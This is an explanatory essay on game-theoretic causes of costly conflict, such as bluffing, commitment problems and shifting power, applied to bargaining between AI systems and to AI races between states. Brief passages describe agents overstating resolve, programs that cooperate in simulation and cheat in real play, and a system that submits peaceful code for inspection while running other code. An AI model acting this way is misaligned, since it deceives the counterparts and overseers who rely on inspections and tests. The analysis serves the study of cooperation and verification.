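# Threats, extortion and the causes of costly conflict between AI systems

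## Why costly conflict needs explaining

Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. The usual example is a war that ends at a border both governments could have agreed on before it started. Other examples are a lawsuit whose legal fees use up the disputed estate, and a threat that the threatener carries out, harming itself as well, after the target refuses its demand. Political scientists and economists have a well-developed theory of how parties get into such situations. AI safety researchers have used it to ask whether AI systems that bargain, make threats or direct weapons could get into them too, and whether greater intelligence would help prevent this.

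Much of that theory goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), an article by James Fearon, a political scientist then at the University of Chicago. The article asks why wars recur even though they are costly. Leaders may be irrational, or they may collect the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thought both explanations mattered, but he set them aside to ask whether leaders who count the costs correctly could still end up fighting.

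Most scholars before James Fearon thought that war between rational states needed little explanation, since both sides can see it as a gamble worth taking. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz added that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon objected that neither answer explains why the two sides fail to agree on a settlement that would leave both better off. A war ends in some division of whatever the sides fought over. If they had agreed to that division at the start, each would have kept the soldiers and money it lost in the fighting. Economists call such an outcome inefficient *ex post*, meaning in hindsight. War is inefficient in this sense even when the losses are small or the winner gains more than it spent. An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to identify what stopped them from making the deal beforehand.

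The assumption that the parties are sensible is meant to make conflict harder to explain. In a lecture, *Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) argued that if even fully rational actors have reason to fight, no amount of goodwill or mutual understanding will remove the cause, and anger and stupidity only make things worse. Better reasoning might spare AI systems some of the blunders of human leaders, but it would not by itself remove a cause of war that affects even perfect reasoners.

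### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 in total, such as a strip of land or a stock of computing power. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting also costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize.

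A's expected return from fighting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B. So A prefers a settlement to war whenever its share x is larger than p − c_A. B prefers a settlement whenever its share 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently, whenever x is smaller than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B, the amount that a war would destroy.

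If the prize is worth 1, p = 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, either side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A gets 0.58, B gets 0.42 and still does better than by fighting. If A holds out for 0.65, B would get 0.35 and would rather fight.

If A is stronger, with p = 0.7, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8 but stays just as wide. A's strength therefore changes which deals are reasonable, but not whether one exists. If each side's cost of fighting falls to 0.01, the range at p = 0.5 shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.51, and a small misjudgement by either side can push a demand outside it. Because the model measures costs relative to the value of the prize, raising the stakes narrows the range in the same way.

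Slantchev gives an example in which both sides expect to profit from war but could do better by settling. The territory is worth $10 billion, A has a 65% chance of winning, and fighting would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion. A therefore expects to gain $4.5 billion from war and B $2.5 billion. On the older view, both sides have a reason to fight because both gains are positive. But these gains are also the least each side would accept in a settlement, and they total only $7 billion. Settling leaves another $3 billion to share, and splitting it evenly would give A $6 billion in total and B $4 billion.

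The result rests on four assumptions, three of which Fearon names. The sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ, because two overconfident sides can each hold out for more than the other will concede. They must not like gambling for its own sake. The prize must be divisible, if necessary through side payments. The set-up also assumes that both sides' costs of fighting are positive, so neither enjoys the fight.

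The assumption about gambling may not hold for AI systems. A party that prefers a sure half to a coin toss for the whole will accept somewhat less than it would expect to win on average by fighting, even if war costs nothing, so caution widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Fearon doubted that many leaders had preferred the gamble, because such a leader resembles a compulsive gambler who keeps staking the state until it is lost. He allowed Hitler as a possible exception. His judgement was about human politicians, and nobody has a comparable record for AI systems.

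### Efficiency and equilibrium

An outcome is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Every split of the whole prize is efficient, even a very lopsided one, because a larger share for A means a smaller one for B. A war that costs each side 0.1 leaves them only 0.8 in total, so it is not efficient.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. In another version of Fearon's model, A seizes some share of the prize and B then either accepts this or goes to war. With p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 for each side, A does best to take 0.6. B then gets 0.4 whether it accepts or fights, so it gains nothing by going to war. If A took less, it would have less, and if it took more, B would go to war, which is worth only 0.4 to A. When neither side has private information, A therefore takes p + c_B and there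 is no war, though B would probably consider the terms unfair.

Some equilibria are inefficient. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other does, confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence, so both confess and serve five years, when both could have served one by staying silent. Parties can also fail to reach an equilibrium at all, because equilibrium requires each to be right about the other's strategy, and they may be wrong.

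### Who the parties are

Fearon's parties are states, and he treats each one as a single decision-maker. In conflicts involving AI, a party may be an AI agent acting for a person or company, an AI system with its own goals, or a state or faction that uses AI. The dispute need not involve armies. The 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts any attempt to settle a dispute over resources as bargaining, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. Its examples include the allocation of computing power and the instructions for a successor system that several AIs train jointly.

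When an AI agent acts for a principal (another person or body), it is harder to say whose losses count. If two purchasing agents walk away from a contract that both firms needed, the firms have suffered a costly conflict, whatever the agents themselves were pursuing. The agents are roughly like Fearon's self-serving leaders, who make the choice while others bear the losses. But if an AI system pursues its own goals, the model should include its own preferences, and two such systems might see little loss in a war that ruins the people living around them.

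*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series of posts on costly conflict between AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The series was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that studies how to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale from advanced AI. It concentrates on "unendorsed conflict", which results from decisions by AI systems that none of their human principals would endorse after proper reflection. This definition excludes cases where a principal knowingly orders an unjustified attack, and Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni admit that "proper reflection" is vague.

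### The causes of breakdown

If a range of acceptable deals exists, why do parties fail to land in it? Fearon accepted three answers as logically sound.

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has reason to misrepresent them in order to get better terms.
- Commitment problems: a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it and no authority could hold it to its word.
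- Indivisible issues: the prize allows only a few possible settlements, and none of them may fall inside the range.

Fearon put little weight on indivisibility, since parties can usually compensate each other or trade across several issues. Powell (2006) later argued that even when the stakes are indivisible, there are settlements both sides prefer to fighting. Slantchev adds the costs of peace, which the basic model leaves out by treating a settlement as free to maintain. A party may have to spend heavily to stop a rival from gaining power.

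These all explain how war can happen at all. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke objected that they cannot account for any particular war, and that asking why one crisis ended in fighting is like asking why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon had anticipated a version of this objection. He acknowledged that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present, so neither can explain why one dispute turned violent and another did not. Explaining that requires looking at what varies, such as how fast power is shifting. The objection matters more to historians of a single war than to people who want to make a whole class of conflicts rarer.

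The CLR series extends Fearon's list. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the series' second post, gives six ways in which rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative:

- A party holds private information that it cannot disclose or has no incentive to disclose.
- The parties cannot credibly commit themselves to a cooperative outcome.
- The prize is indivisible and the parties have no way to settle the matter by lot.
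- The parties settle into an inefficient equilibrium although an efficient one is available, like two hunters who could catch a stag together but each go after a hare.
- The parties miscoordinate, as when two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource before either can see what the other has done, an example from DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.
- A party rules out cooperation because it suspects that its counterpart would punish a cooperator but spare a defector.

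Spite is not on the list because of how costly conflict is defined here. If one side would rather fight than accept any settlement, no alternative exists that everyone prefers, so the conflict does not count as costly. Clifton treats such preferences separately, as extremes of a spectrum whose milder forms narrow the bargaining range and so make the listed causes more dangerous. Indivisibility is harder to classify. According to a footnote to the post, rational agents who fight over an indivisible prize are not behaving inefficiently, but the appendix lists the same situation as a cause of inefficiency when the agents cannot draw lots. The two claims are compatible if a lottery counts among the outcomes the agents could have agreed on, but this is not explained in the post.

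### Why the list may be nearly complete

Clifton says the taxonomy is exhaustive, apart from a few implausible edge cases, if the agents maximise expected utility. Such an agent assigns a probability and a value to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Clifton argues informally that the taxonomy is complete, by dividing up the cases.

For agents who are in equilibrium and have no secrets from each other, Clifton relies on a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. It applies to agents who can make conditional commitments, which are binding policies of the form "I will do X if you are bound to do Y", and who can also randomise together, for instance by tossing a coin that all of them see. Such agents can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the war model above,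 each side could bind itself to accept half if the other is bound to do the same, and to fight otherwise, and neither would gain by backing out. So if every equilibrium of a game without secrets is inefficient, the agents must lack either the ability to make conditional commitments or the ability to randomise together.

When agents have private information, one that is unsure of its rival's strength may find it worthwhile to demand a lot and accept some risk of war. If disclosure would have made a peaceful equilibrium possible, something must have prevented disclosure, and the entry on private information covers those obstacles. If an efficient equilibrium exists and the agents still end up in a bad one, the hunters' case applies.

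The remaining possibility is that the agents are not in equilibrium because at least one has misjudged the other's strategy. Either they all played strategies that could have led to an efficient outcome but miscoordinated, or at least one played a strategy that could never lead to one. Clifton finds only one reason why a rational agent able to make conditional commitments would play such a strategy, the fear of a counterpart who punishes cooperation, and thinks it implausible. Clifton also considers the hunters' case unlikely between rational agents, so the post's main text concentrates on private information, inability to commit and miscoordination.

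The steps about equilibrium are stronger because they rely on a proven result. The other steps cover every case largely because their categories are broad. Any wrong guess about another agent's strategy can count as miscoordination, so the label does not help a designer understand why the guess was wrong or predict how often such errors will happen. The whole list is also broad because, as Clifton concedes in a footnote, inefficiency includes both negotiations that waste a little of the prize and catastrophic wars.

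The taxonomy is also restricted to expected-utility maximisers. Clifton expects it to hold whichever decision theory the agents use to compute their expectations, although some theories would lead them to fight less often. It does not cover agents that maximise nothing consistently, and the AI systems people train and deploy may be like that. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* does not assume that agents maximise expected utility, or that their beliefs about each other are accurate enough to bring them to an equilibrium. In exchange, it assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that no agent has private information. This rules out both of Fearon's main causes, leaving incompatible commitments as the only cause of conflict in the model.

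## Hidden information and the incentive to bluff

In the basic model, each side knows its chance of winning and how much a war would hurt the other, so A can work out exactly how far to push. Real adversaries keep some of this secret. A state guards its war plans, and only its own leaders know how much loss they would tolerate. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 90%, and war would do each of them harm worth 0.1 of the prize, neither will take less than 0.8 of the prize, so no split satisfies both. Fearon added that fully rational parties can disagree like this only if they hold different information, since the same evidence should lead them to the same estimate. He also showed that two sides that agree completely about who would win can still go to war if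 one of them does not know how much the war would hurt the other.

### The risk-return trade-off

As in the earlier example, the prize is worth 1, both sides know they are equally likely to win a war, and fighting would cost A 0.1. This time, fighting would cost B either 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. Game theorists call the possible versions of a player its types, so B is either a tough type (cost 0.05) or a weak type (cost 0.3). A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

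The tough type expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.55. The weak type expects only 0.2, so it accepts any demand up to 0.8. A therefore has two sensible options, demanding 0.55 or demanding 0.8. A demand below 0.55 gives A less without making B any more likely to accept. A demand between 0.55 and 0.8 leads to war with the tough type, as 0.8 does, but earns less from the weak type. If q is the probability that B is weak, A's prospects are as follows.

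| A demands | If B is tough | If B is weak | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | B accepts; A gets 0.55, B 0.45 | B accepts; A gets 0.55, B 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | War; A expects 0.4, B 0.45 | B accepts; A gets 0.8, B 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.4q |

Demanding 0.8 gives A more on average when 0.4 + 0.4q exceeds 0.55, or when q is above 0.375. A then takes the gamble, and war follows if B is tough. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, it expects 0.6 from the gamble, but half the time it ends up in a war from which it expects 0.4 and B expects 0.45, less than the 0.5 each would get from an even split.

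A larger demand brings A a better settlement if B accepts, but it also makes B more likely to refuse. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. Slantchev stresses that A has not made a mistake if B refuses, because it knew the odds and chose to take the risk. In his version of the $10 billion territory dispute, A believes there is a 30% chance that B is tough. A does best by demanding the whole territory, because that demand brings it $8.35 billion on average, compared with $7.5 billion from a safe demand.

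In the worked case, the threshold is the sum of A's cost and the tough type's cost divided by the sum of A's cost and the weak type's cost, or 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375. It doesn't depend on the probability of victory, as long as the demands stay below the whole prize, but it depends a good deal on A's own cost of fighting. If A could fight with cheap machines and its cost fell to 0.01, the threshold would drop to about 0.19, and A would gamble even when it thought B was probably tough.

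### Why talk does not help

A learns nothing if B simply says which type it is, because the weak type will also claim to be tough. The weak type gets 0.45 if A believes that claim and only 0.2 if A knows the truth. Fearon proved that in his model, unless A picks its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. He allowed an exception for parties that meet often enough in similar disputes to build up a reputation.

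In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany supported Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor, and this secrecy kept him from asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

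Strong parties sometimes hide their strength too. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe Japanese announcements, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by revealing its plans.

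An AI agent negotiating for a company or a state would have the same reason to overstate its willingness to walk away, because this argument does not depend on human psychology. The section on simulated crises covers whether current language models do bluff.

### Signals that cost something

Fearon argued that to be informative, a signal must be costly in such a way that a less resolved party might not want to send it. In the worked case, the tough type would not send any costly signal, because even if A believed it, A would offer exactly 0.45, which the tough type already expects from war. Suppose instead that once A is convinced of B's type, the two sides split evenly what they save by not fighting. B then gets 0.525 if known to be tough and 0.4 if known to be weak. Passing for tough is worth 0.125 to the weak type, and being believed is worth 0.075 to the tough type, which could otherwise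 get 0.45 by fighting. A signal tells them apart if it costs the weak type more than 0.125 and the tough type less than 0.075. Burning money would not work, because both types would lose the same amount, and any sum large enough to deter the weak type would also deter the tough one.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their own hands by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Slantchev argues that military moves do both at once. Such signals can make war more likely. Mobilisation is convincing partly because it creates a real danger of war, which a resolved state fears less than an irresolute one.

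Tying hands may also reveal less than it seems to. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, modelled a leader who can publicly commit to obtaining a certain share of a divisible prize and is penalised for accepting less. Such a commitment raises the minimum the leader can accept and forces the other side to offer more, so a weak type wants to make it too. A tough type can distinguish itself only by committing to more than the other side would ever concede. The other side then knows that it faces a tough type, but they still fight because no split is acceptable to both.

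Tarar and Leventoğlu found that public commitments can lower the risk of war in another way. If both types of B in the worked case make the same commitment, A learns nothing about B. But if the commitment means that even the weak type would rather fight than accept less than 0.35, the most A can now get from that type is 0.65. A therefore gambles on demanding that much only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to be weak.

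Fighting can also signal toughness. In one of Slantchev's examples, each battle costs a weak B $500 million and a tough B $100 million, and A will concede $2.5 billion once it is convinced that B is tough. Five battles would cost a weak B the full $2.5 billion, so a B that fights them must be tough. Slantchev calls the arithmetic drastically simplified, and it doesn't explain why a tough B would stop after five battles. A tough B would end up with $2 billion, but could expect $2.5 billion by fighting the war to the end, so it would stop early only if A offered more than $2.5 billion.

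The idea that wars reveal information fits some of the historical record. By Slantchev's count, 64% of wars since 1815 ended in a compromise while both sides could still fight, and the median war lasted less than six months. But the idea fits civil wars badly. Of 123 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted more than five years and 39 more than ten, and Slantchev doubts that enemies could need over a decade to learn enough about each other.

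### When the ability to prove something forces disclosure

AI systems might be able to offer proof instead of these signals, since one program can in principle show another its code. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument implying that the ability to prove one's type can be enough for it to be revealed.

Suppose B's cost of war is 0.05, 0.15 or 0.3, that B can prove which, and that the two sides split the savings from peace evenly. The toughest type, with a cost of 0.05, will offer proof, because if it stays silent A will group it with weaker types and offer it less. A then knows that a silent B has a cost of at least 0.15, so the middle type will also offer proof to avoid being taken for the weakest. Only the weakest type gains nothing from proof, and A can infer its cost from its silence. This process, which economists call unravelling, reveals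 B's cost without anyone having to compel disclosure or catch a lie.

Unravelling can fail if proof takes substantial resources, or if A is unsure whether B can prove anything, because B's silence may then mean inability rather than weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a case in which neither problem arises and disclosure still fails. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 will not risk a sneak attack with only a 50% chance of choosing the right one. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if country 1 thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it makes a low offer that leads to war.

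Who gains from disclosure depends on how the parties divide the savings from peace. In the original worked case, A takes all of them, so the other party's tough type gains nothing by proving its toughness and will stay silent if disclosure has even a slight disadvantage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a broad class of similar situations, in which a party that learns the other's type leaves the other with only the minimum it would accept. In some equilibria of these games, the informed party does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

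### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side disclose information only to a counterpart that has made the right commitments. Country 2 would bind itself to let inspectors into its bases if, and only if, country 1 had bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to settle the dispute in an agreed way. For the settlement, Clifton suggests a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction.

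The main result, also proved in DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), is a folk theorem, which describes all the outcomes that players can sustain in equilibrium. Agents with these abilities can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others did their best to keep its payoff low, so an efficient outcome is always possible. In the proof, all the agents adopt matching commitments. As long as everyone does, they reveal their types to one another and carry out the deal. If one agent departs from the plan, the others share their information among themselves, keep it from the defector, and punish it.

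An earlier theorem by the game theorist Françoise Forges covered agents who have private information and can make conditional commitments but cannot prove what they know. A deal between them must give each agent a reason to report its information honestly, whatever that information is, and in some settings no efficient deal does. The standard example is a sale in which neither buyer nor seller knows what the goods are worth to the other. Verified disclosure removes the need for this incentive, because an agent can withhold its information but cannot misstate it.

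The theorem assumes that agents can verifiably disclose information, make binding commitments that depend on one another, and all see the same random signal. It also assumes that they start from the same beliefs about which types are likely. Even then, it proves only that a good equilibrium exists. If several efficient deals are available, agents that aim for different ones can still end up in conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no human institution or AI system had the required transparency and commitment ability, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

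They also sketched how software might do it. The commitments in the proof are brittle because they recognise only their exact counterparts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that judges another program by its behaviour. It runs the other program to see whether that program would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could loop forever, each running the other, so each cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. A program that cheats can exploit this, but by no more than (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

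The programs must also be unable to tell whether they are running for real or inside another program's simulation. Otherwise, a program might cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real game.

### Letting copies inspect each other

Showing another agent one's full code could give away the secrets that the conditions are supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's commitments imply and report only that. If a copy tries to pass on something the other agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. In the example of the two countries, the report could give the terms of a settlement without revealing the location of the weak point. Both agents have to trust the box instead of trusting a mediator with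 their secrets.

Such a check can establish how willing an AI system is to fight only if the code in the box is the code that controls the system outside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton identify this requirement as an obstacle, and the box does not remove it, because an agent could submit a peaceful version of its code and run a different one.

The inspectors must also be able to tell from the code how willing a system is to fight. This would be easiest if the system had an explicit utility function, a formula that scores each outcome, because an inspector could compare the scores for war and peace. A neural network is a large set of learned numbers, and any commitments it has may be implicit in them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained separately could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand. They think neural networks could implement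 their program, and cite Adrian Hutter's work training agents on a simpler program of the same family, but they call the question open.

A developer might instead run the system through many imagined crises and show how often it chose to fight. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) suggests a difficulty with this. It models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and choose which results to show. If the audience is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender could run, and the sender would gain by picking among them, the sender cannot do as well as it could if it were known to run only the promised one. The model is not about AI, but software is easy to test repeatedly, so a rival would want a reliable record of every run as well as the results.

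An agent must be able to reveal its strategy without revealing its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building systems in modules, so that an agent can expose the code that governs its bargaining and keep its private information in a separate module. They also point to secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

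Whether a party will fight depends partly on facts outside its AI system. Inspecting the system's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, would not reveal how many drones its principal owns. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a war simulator that both sides trust, which could give them a shared estimate of who would win. The simulator would need accurate figures from each side, so someone would still have to verify the weapons. Clifton also expects that early systems might be able to start a war before they can build successors transparent enough to make these checks possible. The section on capable AI systems discusses this concern.

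## Shifting power, indivisible prizes and promises that cannot be kept

Two sides that could inspect each other perfectly might still fight. They would know who was likely to win and what a war would cost, and they could see a range of deals that both would prefer to war. But most deals stretch over time, and one side may later have good reason to break its word. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that research on war had focused so much on hidden information that it misread such cases. In the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted. As it found out, war became more likely, because the most Britain would concede was less than what would satisfy him.

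### Why a declining side attacks

Suppose two sides dispute a prize, such as an oilfield, that yields 1 in each of two periods. One side is declining and would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 in the second period. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the rising side expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

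Both would do better under a treaty that gave the declining side 0.7 and the rising side 0.3 in each period, for totals of 1.4 and 0.6. But the rising side would break this treaty in the second period, when it could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war instead of 0.3, and the declining side can predict this.

The rising side can try to pay in advance, but the most it can hand over in the first period is that period's whole income, which is 1. In the second period the declining side could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so if the rising side sets the terms, it will offer only 0.2. Peace is then worth at most 1.2 to the declining side, so it attacks in the first period to get 1.3, even though neither side has misjudged anything.

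This result depends on who sets the terms in the second period. If the declining side could make the final offer, it could give the rising side only 0.6 and keep 0.4, which would bring its total from peace to 1.4 and remove its reason to attack. A steeper decline leads to war no matter who sets the terms.

| Declining side's chance of winning later | Most it can get from peace if the rising side sets the later terms | Most it can get from peace if it sets them itself | What it expects from fighting now |
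|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

### Powell's general condition

Powell generalised this reasoning to any contest over a stream of benefits in which power shifts over time, the parties cannot commit to future divisions, and each can use force to lock in a share, though doing so destroys some of the benefits. His examples include coups and civil wars as well as wars between states.

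Let B be the value of the whole stream, counting future periods at a discount δ (a number below 1 that measures how much the next period matters compared with this one). Each period's benefits are worth 1. Let R be what the rising side can secure by fighting now, R′ what it could secure by fighting in the next period, and D what the declining side can secure by fighting now. To prevent an attack, the rising side must offer at least D. It can give up all of the current period's benefits, worth 1. It cannot credibly promise to take less than R′ afterwards, so the most it can promise from the future is δ(B − R′). Bargaining fails if 1 + δ(B − R′) is less than D. Since B = 1 + δB, this is the same as

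δR′ − R > B − (R + D).

The left-hand term is the growth in what the rising side can take by force. The right-hand term is the bargaining surplus, meaning what remains of the total after each side receives what it could get by fighting. No peaceful bargain holds when the shift in a single period exceeds the surplus. In the two-period example, with no discounting, the shift is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the surplus is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The shift is smaller than the surplus, so war in that example required the rising side to dictate the later terms. The condition would be met if the declining side's later chance of winning fell below 0.2.

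Powell also considers a single, lasting shift in power between patient states when war destroys a fraction d of the benefits. The declining state is sure to attack if the shift in the probability of victory, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war would destroy 10% of the benefits, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. At 20%, the shift must exceed 25 points, and at 50% or more, no shift is large enough.

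### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attacker fights now because its rival's strength is growing, slowly or suddenly, and it expects worse odds later. A pre-emptive attacker fights to gain the advantage of striking first. Suppose two states are evenly matched, attacking first raises a state's chance of winning to 0.65, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize from a first strike. No division gives both 0.52, so each has reason to attack before the other does. If striking first raised the chance only to 0.6, each would expect 0.48, and an even split would satisfy both.

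Powell treats the two kinds of attack as versions of one problem. A state that negotiates when it could strike gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so every round of negotiation shifts power to the other side. But the remedies differ. Making weapons harder to destroy in a surprise attack reduces the temptation to pre-empt but does little to reassure a state that expects its rival to overtake it within a few years.

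Concessions can shift power too, if the disputed thing is itself a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. In a 1996 model, Fearon found that this need not lead to war, even if a state fears that one concession will lead to many more. As long as each concession changes the military balance only slightly, one side gives way step by step and the other never gains by fighting. War breaks out if some concession makes the balance jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell showed that if war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war. Computing power might work in a similar way. Rivals could trade chips back and forth for years without trouble and then find that neither can give up the batch that would let the other automate its AI research.

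Leaders can face a commitment problem at home as well. In one of Powell's models, the faction that governs a country keeps most of whatever the country wins, and a victorious war improves its chance of staying in office. Suppose that the governing faction keeps 90% and its domestic rivals get 10%, and that the faction has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. If each country is equally likely to win the war and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, the faction will reject any settlement that gives its country less than about 74% of the prize, but the other country will concede at most 55%. The domestic rivals could prevent the war by promising the faction a larger share after it leaves office, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once they governed. The leaders of an AI company might resist a negotiated pause for the same reason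 if they expected to lose their jobs because of it.

### Objections to the account

Political Violence at a Glance's blog post *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argued that most large, rapid shifts of power result from a deliberate military investment such as a nuclear programme. When rivals can see each other's programmes clearly, the threat of attack is enough to deter such investments, and peace holds. But when a state can build in secret, its rival may attack on suspicion, even if the state is building nothing. AI development fits this account fairly well, since it is a choice and much of it happens out of sight.

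Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that theories of shifting power do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the two-period example, fighting solves it only because the winner is assumed to keep the prize for good. Many real wars end in a compromise, after which the losing side can recover and rise again. Leventoğlu and Slantchev modelled war as a series of battles with a chance to settle after each one, and found that the wish for peace can make war more likely. Two sides eager to settle cannot credibly threaten a long fight, so a surprise attack seems to carry little risk. The objection also applies to AI. Bombing a data centre delays a rival, but its researchers still know how to build the system, and it now has a reason to hide the next one.

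### A rival close to a decisive lead

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post from September 2025, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's theory to AI. He considers a country about to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and puts the chance that it would then gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. By this he means a lead so great that others could no longer constrain the country, perhaps because its economy outgrew the rest of the world's or because it could destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

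Today a state that breaks a treaty risks losing trade and allies. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties, so none of its earlier promises would bind it. In Delaney's view, its rivals could accept another state having ASI if they could be sure of keeping their independence and a share of the wealth. Because nobody can give them that assurance, they may attack before the system is finished. Delaney calls this pre-emptive war, but in the terms used here it is preventive, since the attacker fears the rival's future strength more than an imminent strike.

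Cotton-Barratt (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. If AI automated scientific and technological research, military technology would change much faster than it does now, and Cotton-Barratt argues that there might no longer be a peaceful arrangement that every state had an interest in maintaining.

Two readers of Delaney's post disagreed with him. One, who had studied the question for some time, put the chance of a decisive advantage at under 10%. This reader argued that it would be very hard to reliably destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate or to surpass the best human hackers, and that there may be defences against drone swarms, and expected governments to be just as sceptical. The other thought that governments would mostly see even ASI as a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would appear gradually, more like the spread of computers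 through the armed forces than the invention of nuclear weapons.

Powell's condition for war depends heavily on how likely a decisive advantage is. Suppose two patient states are evenly matched, and a decisive advantage would guarantee the leader victory while anything less would leave the balance as it is. With a 50% chance of a decisive advantage, the leader's average chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Its rival then gains by attacking only if war would destroy less than a fifth of what they are fighting over. With a 10% chance, the limit is a little under 5%. Even if the advantage were certain, the limit would be a third. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so by this calculation Delaney's argument leads to war only if leaders expect the fighting to stay limited or would rather see both countries ruined than live under the other's control.

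The first reader's case against a decisive advantage is a claim about technology, and 2026 systems may already have weakened the part about hacking. The second reader's point is about what governments believe. It would hold even if Delaney were right about the technology, because a government that does not notice a shift in power will not attack to stop it. But a government that wrongly expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack without cause. RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* that uncertainty may strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or may make leaders unwilling to run great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

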